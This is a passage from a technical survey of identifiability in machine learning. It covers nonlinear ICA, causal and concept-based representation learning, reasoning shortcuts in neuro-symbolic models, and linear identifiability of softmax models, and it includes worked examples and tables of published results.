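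Non-Gaussian sources no longer help either, because a nonlinear function can make them Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a second counterexample, from a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, which stretches each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the pair, and then reverses the stretching. With the evenly spread sources above and a 45-degree rotation, (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new pair has the same distribution as the old one, but each of its values depends on both sources.

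The same problem arose again in machine learning research on disentanglement, which tries to make each coordinate of a representation track one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved an impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. It shows that, for two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many models generate the same distribution of x from factors that are thoroughly mixed versions of one another. A representation that is disentangled for one of these models is entangled for another, and both models fit the observations equally well.

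The theorem is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it doesn't account for any special structure in real data. The paper also notes that a training method might happen to favour the right solution, which would be an inductive bias of the kind seen in the models trained on strings of a's and b's. The alternative is to add evidence or restrict the candidates, and most later theorems use both approaches.

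### An auxiliary variable

One remedy uses a second observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of recording, that changes the distribution of the factors. Suppose the same unknown function g mixes two zero-mean Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, in three recording sessions. Both have variance 1 in session 0. In session 1 the variance of z₁ drops to 1/3, and in session 2 the variance of z₂ drops to 1/3 instead.

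The density of x in a session is the density of z multiplied by a term for how much g stretches space at that point. This term is the same in every session, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = 0.55 − z₁².

The left side comes from the observations alone, so it gives z₁² for every x without knowledge of g. Session 2 gives z₂² in the same way. If there were only one further session, and both variances dropped to 1/3 in it, the comparison would give only z₁² + z₂². Every rotation preserves this sum, so the factors would again be unidentifiable.

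Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a general theorem. The theorem covers n factors that are independent of one another once u is known. The log density of each factor depends on u through the weights on k functions of the factor, called sufficient statistics. In the example, k is 1 and the statistic is z². If both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian change with u, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z².

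The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u. There are nk unknown statistics, and each comparison with a baseline session gives one linear equation in them, so solving for them takes nk comparisons plus the baseline. The equations must also be linearly independent, so the sessions have to differ in nk separate ways. Five factors with changing means and variances (n = 5, k = 2) require 11 sessions.

The mixing function must be injective, so that different factors never give the same observation, and any noise must be additive. Under these conditions, the statistics in any two models that fit the data are related by an invertible linear map and a shift. With some extra smoothness, the linear map reduces to a reordering if each factor has at least two statistics (k ≥ 2), or has one that is not monotonic, such as z², which falls and then rises. The factors are then identifiable up to their order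 and an invertible function applied to each one.

The reduction fails for Gaussians if only their means change. Rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance gives two independent Gaussians with rotated means, so the rotated model fits every session. If the variances were unequal, the rotation would be detectable. In session 1 above, for example, a 45-degree rotation produces a covariance of −1/3, which contradicts the assumption of independence.

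Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. They paired each recovered factor with a true one and averaged the correlations, a measure called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Their method scored above 0.95, while three similar methods that did not use u failed to recover the factors. They also claimed in the published paper that the theorem held for discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, so the theorem does not cover data such as text.

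### Interventions on latent causes

Independence is often the wrong assumption, because the variables people care about tend to affect each other. In causal representation learning, the latent variables can cause one another, and the goal is to recover both the variables and the graph of causes. For example, let V₁ be sunshine and V₂ be temperature, with V₂ = V₁ + U₂ in suitable units, where U₂ stands for everything else that affects temperature. A method that assumes independent factors could return V₁ and U₂, which fit the data perfectly even though U₂ is not temperature. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the spurious ICA solution.

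A perfect intervention, which removes all influence of a variable's causes, can rule out the spurious solution. Suppose a thermostat sets the temperature (V₂) regardless of the sun (V₁). V₂ is now independent of V₁, so V₂ − V₁, which the spurious solution treats as a separate factor, depends on V₁. An imperfect intervention may not rule it out. For example, if gusts of wind only make U₂ more variable, V₁ and U₂ remain independent and the spurious solution still fits.

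Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two latent variables are identifiable from one dataset without interventions and one dataset from a perfect intervention on each variable, even if the analyst doesn't know which variable each intervention targeted. Their result for any known number of variables requires two different perfect interventions on each variable, so five variables need ten datasets. The analyst must also know which datasets share a target.

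The first step of the proof resembles comparing recording sessions. The joint density of sunshine and temperature is p(v₁) p(v₂ given v₁), and an intervention on sunshine changes only p(v₁). The density after the intervention divided by the density before it therefore depends only on v₁. If a rival model represents the same intervention as a change to its own variable z₁, its ratio depends only on z₁. The two ratios must be equal on the data. The theorem assumes that the true ratio changes strictly with v₁, so v₁ must be a function of z₁ alone.

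Other assumptions exclude the remaining rival models. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and every combination of latent values must be possible. Faithfulness rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. The theorem for two variables also requires a "genericity" condition, which rules out interventions that happen to be finely tuned to the undisturbed system. Such interventions could allow a rival model in which their targets are swapped.

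The recovered variables are still known only up to an invertible function of each, and up to any reordering that preserves the causal graph. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventions cannot remove this ambiguity. As a result, no one can predict the temperature in degrees after a new intervention. But the strength of a causal influence, measured by how much the joint distribution changes when one arrow in the graph is cut, is the same for every member of the equivalence class. It is therefore still possible to tell whether sunshine affects temperature more in one dataset than in another.

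In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that causal assumptions are needed to recover the graph but may not be needed to recover the variables. They show that 31 published results follow from one more general principle, that some known part of the latent structure stays the same across datasets while the rest changes. The change need not be a valid causal intervention. The proof step above supports their view, since it uses only the fact that one term of the density changed and the other did not.

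### Contrasts between classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, identify latent concepts from the differences between labelled classes. Their theorem relies on which concepts vary with which classes, though this pattern need not be known in advance. It does not assume a particular family of distributions.

Suppose sharks are associated with the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles with "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts into three groups: "shell", "ocean", and "predator" with "sleek body". It does not separate "predator" from "sleek body", because both are associated with sharks and neither with turtles.

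Recovering every concept requires more classes. The paper's running example, shown here with invented concept names, has three concepts and four classes.

| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fins | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stripes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The condition, called structural diversity, requires that for each concept, some class has it and a group of other classes together have every other concept but lack that one. Class 1 has a shell, and class 3 has everything except a shell. For fins, class 2 has them and class 1 has everything else. For stripes, class 1 has them and class 4 has everything else. Each concept can then be identified up to the order of the concepts and an invertible function specific to each. Concepts that do not vary with class, such as lighting, can be separated from the others only as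 a block, unless further conditions hold.

The theorem also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class, and that the fitted model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. The first assumption is doubtful for many natural concepts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wings and feathers become independent once we know that an animal is a bird, but larger birds tend to have both larger wings and longer feathers. They acknowledge that structural diversity can fail too. If all dog breeds are furry and bark, comparing breeds cannot separate furriness from barking.

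They applied the method to five sets of real images. On pictures of clothing, changing one recovered variable altered what looked like the sleeve length of a pullover, and changing another altered the heel height of a boot. On face photographs, some concepts remained entangled. These datasets do not include the true values of the concepts, so the evidence is that people looked at the altered images and found names that fit. People might also give the name "sleeve length" to a variable that changes sleeve length together with something less visible.

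### Chosen concepts instead of all factors

The generative process behind a photograph may involve a thousand factors, but most users care about only a few. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) therefore aims to recover only chosen concepts. It treats a simple concept, such as redness, as a direction a in a latent space. The concept's value for an image with latent vector z is the inner product v = ⟨a, z⟩.

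The evidence is a base dataset and several filtered ones. Each filtered dataset favours images in which one or more concepts are close to chosen values, with Gaussian error. Suppose one dataset favours a redness of 0.8, another favours 0.2, and the error has variance 0.1. Each density is the base density multiplied by a bell curve in v, so the base density cancels in the comparison:

log p₀.₈(x) − log p₀.₂(x) = 6v + constant.

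If this quantity is 3 higher for one image than for another, the first image is redder by 0.5. An analyst can recover redness up to scale and shift without knowing the target values or the error variance.

With n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 2 datasets, including the base one, and that number is usually enough. The filters must vary sufficiently, and for each pair of concepts some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. Under these conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to order, scale and shift, but nothing else about the latent space is. Rajendran and colleagues estimate that identifying five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions takes about seven datasets, while recovering the whole space would take about 1,000 datasets.

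| Result | Datasets for five factors or concepts | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | 6 if k is 1, 11 if k is 2 | Order and an invertible function of each factor, under the extra conditions |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | 10, in known pairs | Reordering that preserves the graph, and an invertible function of each variable |
| Zheng and colleagues | No fixed number, but the classes must be structurally diverse | Order and an invertible function of each concept that varies with class |
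| Rajendran and colleagues | 7 | Order, scale and shift of each chosen concept |

Rajendran and colleagues' method reached an MCC of 0.87 in simulations with four concepts in an eight-dimensional latent space. They also steered a language model towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a set of misleading questions from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent. The best earlier steering method they tried reached 28.8 per cent. This experiment does not test the theorem, because the researchers assumed that the model already represents truthfulness as a direction.

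When factors are known only up to order, none of these theorems show which named concept each factor corresponds to. The 2025 paper *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* uses a small number of labels to match recovered factors to named concepts, and proves how well this works with limited data when the matching is linear.

### The shared premises

All of these theorems assume that the observation determines the factors. If a ball rolls behind a wall, pictures with the ball in different hidden positions are identical, and no number of datasets will recover its position. Additive noise is easier to handle, since a standard argument can remove its effect on the distribution of x, but the amount of noise in real sensors often varies with the signal.

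Most of these theorems also assume a true set of factors to recover. The colour of a lamp can be described by its red, green and blue levels or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and each description determines the other. An experimenter with one dial for each of the three colours would recover the red, green and blue levels, while someone with dials for hue, saturation and brightness would recover those instead. The recovered factors are therefore the variables that the interventions or sessions change separately, which may not be the ones people have words for. Rajendran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not assuming that their latent space is the true mechanism, but they assume that the chosen concepts are directions in it.

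The third premise, that the distributions of the hidden factors vary enough, is hard to check because those factors are not observed. Khemakhem and colleagues argue that it almost always holds when the distributions vary at random. Even then, if data are limited, two sessions that differ in nearly the same way may give equations that are independent in principle but too similar to be useful.

### A test with known factors

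Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a physical test instead. A lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The five factors are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values. They also built a noise-free simulator of the apparatus to find out whether a failure came from the real optics.

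They tried three methods, each representing a different approach, and none consistently recovered the factors.

- The first method uses interventions on each factor and received 60,000 images. It reached an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones, and five runs on the real images gave very different causal graphs.
- The second compares different views of the same event, such as an image and a sensor reading, to find the factors they share. It recovered the lamp's colours but not the filter angles, even when the second view was a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly.
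- The third, CITRIS, follows a system over time and is told which factor was intervened on at each step. The score for matching each learned variable to its own factor, which should be near 1, was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data.

The images did contain the information, since a network trained with the correct answers reliably recovered all five factors from new images. Gamella and colleagues attribute the first failure to noise in the real mixing process, which the method assumes is deterministic. This explanation is convincing because the simulator differs from the apparatus mainly in having no noise. The other two methods did about equally badly on real and simulated data, so the optics alone cannot explain their failure. It may also come from optimisation, the choice of network or too little data, even though Gamella and colleagues searched a large range of training settings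 and had help from some of the methods' developers.

The test was favourable in one respect, since the experimenters chose the distribution of the factors to suit each method and only the mixing was outside their control. In field data, the distribution is also unknown. Yao and colleagues describe an ecology benchmark by Cadei and colleagues (2024) that offers several views and some interventions, but they could not directly apply existing methods for views or interventions because the methods' assumptions did not match the data. Yao and colleagues improved the estimates of a treatment's effect by choosing invariances suited to the experiment. This shows that the representation was useful for that estimate, which is a weaker result than recovering the latent factors.

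## Concepts recovered from labels

Labels also provide evidence about hidden variables, because they often depend on those variables through a rule. If drivers stop for pedestrians and for red lights, a decision to stop gives some information about what was on the road. Whether such labels identify the concepts depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the data and the functions the model can learn.

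Two families of models place a layer of named concepts between the input and the label. In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a neural network extracts concepts from the input, and a simple inference layer predicts the label from them. The training data often includes concept labels too, but these are expensive to collect, and many later models do without them. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, such as the model that adds digits, engineers write the inference layer in advance as a logical rule, so training adjusts only the concept extractor.

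### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues use an example from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labelled with driving decisions. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the concept extractor labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, the model still makes the right decision in every scene, because the rule treats the two alike. But its explanations are wrong, because it reports a red light as the reason when it stops for a pedestrian.

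Suppose engineers then reuse the extractor in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. The extractor labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Swapping the two concepts did not affect the decisions of an ordinary car, which stops for both, but the ambulance's new rule depends on the difference between them.

### Counting the shortcuts

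Write g for the true concepts in a scene and α(g) for the concepts that the extractor reports when the true ones are g. Write β for the inference layer, which maps concepts to a label, and β* for the true rule. If engineers supply the rule, then β = β*, and the model fits the labels when

β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct α, which leaves every g unchanged, is one of the maps that satisfy the condition, so the number of reasoning shortcuts is the number of such maps minus one. The formula counts only deterministic maps, which always assign the same concepts to the same g.

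In the driving example, let (1, 0) stand for a pedestrian and no red light. The rule gives "go" for (0, 0) and "stop" for the other three combinations. If all four occur in training, α must map (0, 0) to itself but can map each "stop" combination to any of the three "stop" combinations. That gives 1 × 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. If no training scene contains both a pedestrian and a red light, α(1, 1) can be any of the four combinations, and the number of shortcuts rises to 35.

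In general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the number of maps that fit by M to the power M. Adding a third concept, a green light that the car needs to go, leaves seven of the eight combinations with the label "stop", so 7⁷, or 823,543, maps fit.

Restricting the extractor can sharply reduce the number of shortcuts. Suppose the label records whether two binary digits differ (XOR). Of the 256 maps from pairs to pairs, 16 fit the labels, and 15 of those are shortcuts. If the same extractor must read each digit separately, only four maps are possible and two fit the labels, the correct one and a shortcut that swaps 0 with 1.

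### Learning the rule as well

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to models that also learn the inference layer. In these models, the names of the concepts are arbitrary. A model might set its first concept to 1 when there is no red light and its second to 1 when there is a pedestrian. This is not an error if the inference layer outputs "stop" when the first is 0 or the second is 1.

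Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if two conditions hold:

- Each learned concept equals one true concept, up to a reordering of the concepts and an invertible relabelling of each one's values.
- The inference layer undoes these changes and then applies the true rule.

Many theorems about latent factors leave a similar ambiguity, but without the requirement on β. People can recover the names of the learned concepts afterwards by comparing them with some labelled examples. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the labels perfectly but lacks the intended semantics.

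The main example is MNIST-SumParity, a task in which the label records whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. In a version with only the digits 0 to 3, one extractor reads each digit separately. With the rule given, the extractor must either preserve the parity of all four digits or flip all four. Either way, each digit has two possible readings, which makes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 maps. If the model can also swap the two images, the total doubles to 64, including the correct map.

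When the model also learns the rule, the extractor only has to avoid giving an even digit and an odd digit the same value, and the count rises to about 100,000. Bortolotti and colleagues say these two figures are for digits 0 to 4, but the figures match the four digits 0 to 3. For five digits, their table lists about 370 shortcuts with the rule given and 116 million joint shortcuts.

Much of this increase comes from parts of the rule that the model never uses. The learned rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of values. An extractor that reports every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 uses only four entries, so the other 12 can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. If rules that differ only in unused entries count as one, there are about 127 joint shortcuts, compared with 63 shortcuts when the rule is given. The gap widens with more digits, reaching about 4.2 million compared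 with 262,000 for eight digits.

### A condition for identifiability

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under three premises, the count of deterministic maps also covers models that assign probabilities to several concepts at once. If it did not, the count would be of limited use.

- Invertibility means that each input determines its true concepts. This fails if a lorry hides a pedestrian.
- Determinism means that the true concepts determine the label.
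- Extremality is a condition on the inference layer. Take two combinations of concepts that lead to different labels. Spreading probability over both must not make any label more probable than the more decisive of the two combinations would.

According to the theorem, if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that satisfies extremality and fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics.

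Digit sums illustrate the role of extremality. A model that gives probability 0.5 to each of the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) predicts sums of 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each, so it predicts neither with certainty. Any probabilistic α is a weighted average of deterministic ones, and extremality means, roughly, that the average fits the labels perfectly only if each deterministic α in it does. If every deterministic α that fits perfectly is correct, then so is every probabilistic one that does.

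The full digit-sum task meets the condition even when the model learns the rule. If a single extractor gave images of two different digits, a and b, the same value, the inference layer could not distinguish (a, a) from (b, b), whose sums differ. So every digit gets its own value, and the labels determine the rest of the table. The parity task fails the condition because (0, 0) and (2, 2) have the same label.

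### What trained models learn

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models on both tasks and on a version of Clevr, a set of images of simple three-dimensional objects. The class of each image depends on the shape, size, colour and material of its objects. The researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as they could, then scored the learned rule by feeding it the true concepts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

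| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum | Concept bottleneck, rule learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of sum | Rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity of sum | Concept bottleneck, rule learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | Rule given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Concept bottleneck, rule learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

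No model exceeded a concept F1 of 0.49 on parity. Two of the models that learned the rule used only two of the ten digit values, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a bias towards simple solutions.

The theorem applies only to models that fit the labels as well as possible, and the sum task suggests that a model that falls slightly short can be far from the intended semantics. Without a small extra loss term that spread its predictions over more concepts, the concept bottleneck model still had a label F1 of 0.98, but its concept F1 fell to 0.74 and its rule F1 to 0.37.

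When a shortcut is as simple as the correct solution, which one a model learns may depend on chance. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a model 20 times on the XOR task with images of 0 and 1. The model learned to predict the label in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it mistook each digit for the other.

Bortolotti and colleagues measured the effect on unfamiliar data by removing every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one from the parity task's training set. A model can fit the remaining pairs by assigning 1 to odd digits and 0 to even digits, then subtracting the second value from the first. On the missing pairs, this gives −1 when the answer should be 1. The researchers also tried adding direct supervision, either by labelling the digits or by giving the inference layer the true digits with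 their correct label.

| Digit labels | Rule supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs | Rule F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Supervising the rule alone made no difference to the labels, since the extractor could still take a shortcut. Digit labels alone were not enough either, because the remaining pairs do not determine what the rule should do with an even digit followed by an odd one. Labels on the missing pairs were accurate only with both kinds of supervision, and even then the rule score was 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs.

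Results on real driving images are similar but harder to interpret. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) compared six methods on a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts. All six had a label accuracy of about 0.77, with concept F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.36. A model trained with full concept labels also had a label accuracy of 0.77 but a concept F1 of 0.46, so label accuracy gave almost no indication of concept quality. Shortcuts cannot explain all of the concept errors, however, since most remained under full supervision. The models used fixed image features, which may not contain enough information about some of the concepts.

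### Limited data

Marconato and colleagues review two results that do not require unlimited data or a perfect fit. In one, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the same extractor reads each of an input's k parts separately. They assume that the rule is k-unambiguous, meaning that k copies of one concept always give a different label from k copies of another. Sums of two digits satisfy this, but parity and XOR do not.

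Under this assumption, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most a constant times the kth root of the label error. The root appears because k-unambiguity guarantees a wrong label only when the extractor makes the same mistake on all k copies of a concept. If it makes that mistake independently with probability p on each copy, it does so on all k copies with probability p^k. With two copies, the concept error could therefore be 10 per cent when the label error is only 1 per cent. This is pessimistic for digit sums, because misreading just one of the two digits changes the sum.

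The number of examples that guarantees a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples when k is 2 and about 32 times as many when k is 5.

Yang and colleagues (2024) consider extractors without any such restriction. They measure a rule by the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. In the driving example with three concepts, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is four if the two labels are equally common. If the average is below its maximum, which is seven here, some extractor has zero label loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss.

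### Ways to remove shortcuts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy because they are anchors, meaning direct evidence about the hidden variable. But a flexible extractor can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still be wrong on the others, and 20 binary concepts have more than a million combinations. An extractor that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels because what it learns about one object carries over to other combinations. If the inputs are pairs of digits, for example, what it learns about a digit in one pair applies to every other pair containing that digit.

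Very few anchors can then be enough. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) gave a model one labelled image of each digit, along with altered copies. The model classifies a new image by its distance from the average representation of each digit's examples. During training, it also favours readings that fit both the sum and these distances. It was trained on pairs of digits with the same parity and tested on pairs with different parity. Digit accuracy was 96 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a method that searched the same possible readings without labelled images. An older method that also used one labelled image per digit reached 85 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from the anchors. The approach requires images of the same concept to form distinct clusters, which is easier to arrange for digits than for pedestrians.

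Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share concepts. In the digit example, 60 readings fit the two labelled sums. If each pair also has a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 readings remain. Labelling the product instead leaves four, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues say, incorrectly, that the sum and product leave only the correct reading. That requires all three labels. Additional tasks therefore help when they break a symmetry that the existing ones share.

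Prior knowledge about the concepts can play the same role. In Song and Hoehndorf's digit-sum task, the model could swap the left and right digits. When they added a preference for the correct order, concept F1 rose from about 0.26 to 0.50 with almost no change in label accuracy. This worked because they knew which symmetry to break, and they note that the preference was specific to the task. When they instead added a preference for a shortcut, the model's concepts moved towards that shortcut.

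Some remedies need no extra labels. A reconstruction loss trains the model to rebuild the input from its concepts, which penalises an extractor that reports 3 and 5 as the same digit, but not one that consistently swaps them. Contrastive training has a similar effect because it rewards the model for giving altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones.

On the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues added reconstruction, contrastive training and a loss that spreads predictions over all the concepts. None of these methods, separately or together, improved the concept or rule scores beyond what concept labels had achieved. Contrastive training reduced collapse, the merging of different concepts into one. But the measure of collapse depends only on how many of the available values the extractor uses, so a model can use all ten and still mix up the digits.

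### Models that report their own ambiguity

If some shortcuts remain, a model could at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Marconato and colleagues call such a model shortcut-aware. In the driving example, it would be confident about green lights but uncertain whether an image showed a pedestrian or a red light. Most neuro-symbolic predictors are instead very confident about their wrong concepts.

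One obstacle is that most of these models assign a probability to each concept separately and multiply the probabilities, as if the concepts were independent given the image. Suppose the two images in the XOR task show a 1 and a 0. A shortcut-aware model should give probability 0.5 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). But if each digit has probability 0.5 of being a 1, multiplying gives 0.25 to each of the four pairs, so half of the probability goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that models of this kind can be shortcut-aware only in extremely rare cases.

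They also trained a model with a separate output for each pair of digits, and it learned both the label and the correct 0.5 probabilities. The training loss rewarded it for spreading probability evenly over all the pairs consistent with the label. This is appropriate for XOR but not for full digit sums, where a model trained this way would spread its probability over ten pairs whenever the sum was 9, even though the sums together identify every digit.

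BEARS, a method from 2024, avoids this problem by training several extractors. Each must fit all the labels, and an extra loss term encourages them to use different concepts. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty where the extractors disagree. Song and Hoehndorf measured its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and how often it is right. With three extractors instead of one, the error fell from 0.33 to 0.18 on driving images and from 0.23 to 0.12 on a digit task with few training combinations. On a third task, about the logic of three binary digits, it rose from 0.14 to 0.18. The concepts did not become more accurate on the driving images, where F1 was 0.29 with three extractors and 0.33 with one.

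Shortcut-awareness can still reduce the labelling needed for anchors, because people can label the concepts for which the model's predictions are most uncertain. If two extractors fit the labels perfectly but output different concepts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because both extractors may have learned the same one.

### Concept leakage

Even a concept that matches its labels can carry information not described by its name. This is called concept leakage, and it usually occurs because the extractor passes on a probability, such as 0.05, instead of a yes or no.

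Suppose drivers also stop for fallen trees, but the model has only the two concepts "pedestrian" and "red light". A tree blocks the road in half of the scenes that have no pedestrian or red light. The extractor could give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 when the road is clear and 0.05 when there is a tree. Both values round to "no pedestrian", so concept accuracy is perfect. But a learned inference layer can stop the car whenever there is a red light or the "pedestrian" value exceeds 0.03, which gives the right decision in every scene. The "pedestrian" variable then carries information about trees as well as pedestrians.

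Concept labels discourage this only slightly. With the usual logarithmic loss, reporting 0.05 instead of 0.01 in half of these scenes adds about 0.02 to the average concept loss. Without any information about trees, the model can do no better than giving "stop" a probability of 0.5, for a label loss of 0.69. If training minimises the sum of the two losses, leakage is clearly better. Galván-López and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models are prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce. But in this example every scene has a correct concept label, and adding more labelled scenes would not change the comparison.

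Leakage also makes the model harder to correct. A person who sees that there is no pedestrian might change the value from 0.05 to 0, expecting no effect, but the car would then drive into the tree.

The map α does not capture leakage, because leakage is variation in the extractor's output among inputs with the same true concepts, and α(g) averages over those inputs. The theorem's determinism assumption also excludes the example, since a clear road and a blocked one have the same concepts but different labels. Passing only yes or no to the inference layer would stop this particular leak. To signal an obstacle, the model would then have to make mistakes about trees or report pedestrians that are not there, and people could detect either error with existing labels. Adding "obstacle" to the list of concepts would remove the cause, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

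## Representations recovered from predictions

A label records one fact about an input, but a classifier or language model outputs a probability for every possible label. If there are enough labels, these probabilities determine the network's last internal representation up to an invertible linear map.

### The linear identifiability theorem

The theorem covers models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all labels y′.

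Here f(x) is the representation of the input x, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M numbers for the label y. Their inner product, f(x)·g(y), is the label's score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that ordinary classifiers, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all have this form.

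Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same M, gives the same probabilities for every input. The proof that f′ is a linear transformation of f takes three steps.

1. Choose a reference label y₀ and divide the probability of another label y by that of y₀. The sums in the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The two models have the same ratios, so f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
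2. Write this equation for M different labels. Let L be the square matrix whose columns are the M differences g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the same matrix for the second model. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
3. Assume that some choice of labels makes both matrices invertible. This is the diversity condition. Then f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. The matrix A is invertible and is the same for every input.

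The label vectors must change to compensate. If the representations span all M dimensions, step 1 implies that g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. Only the differences are identifiable, because adding the same vector to every g(y) shifts all the scores for an input equally.

The proof also gives a formula for the representation, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹r(x), where r(x) is the list of M log-ratios. The last layer is therefore a linear function of the model's log-probabilities, and a linear probe on the log-ratios can recover anything that a linear probe on this layer can.

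### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or truck, with M = 2 and truck as the reference label. Let A map (u, v) to (u + v, v). Its inverse transpose maps (u, v) to (u, v − u).

| Quantity | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| f(image 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| f(image 2) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| g(cat) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| g(dog) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
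| g(truck) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scores for image 1: cat, dog, truck | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Scores for image 2: cat, dog, truck | 1, −2, 0 | 1, −2, 0 |
| Angle between the two representations | 90° | 135° |

For example, the second model's cat score for image 1 is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. Both models give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for image 1, and 0.705, 0.035 and 0.260 for image 2. The probabilities match for any image and any invertible A, since (Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = f·g.

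The change preserves linear decodability. If a probe computes w·f(x) + b in the first model, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same answer in the second. Here the probe (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), and both return 2 for image 1 and 1 for image 2. A probe trained on few examples may still do better in one model, because training methods often favour small weights. The change also preserves linear subspaces, so points on a line or plane stay on one, and parallel differences stay parallel. Adding a vector v to the first model's representation has the same effect on the output as adding Av to the second's.

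Two models with identical predictions can differ in the angles, lengths and individual axes of their representations. The first model's first neuron equals the log-odds of cat against truck. The second model's first neuron adds the log-odds of dog to this, so it goes from positive to negative between the two images, while the first model's stays positive. Someone can correctly report that the first network has a cat neuron, but another network with identical predictions may have none. Similarly, a claim that two concepts are unrelated because their directions are at right angles may hold for one network but not for another with the same predictions.

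### When the diversity condition holds

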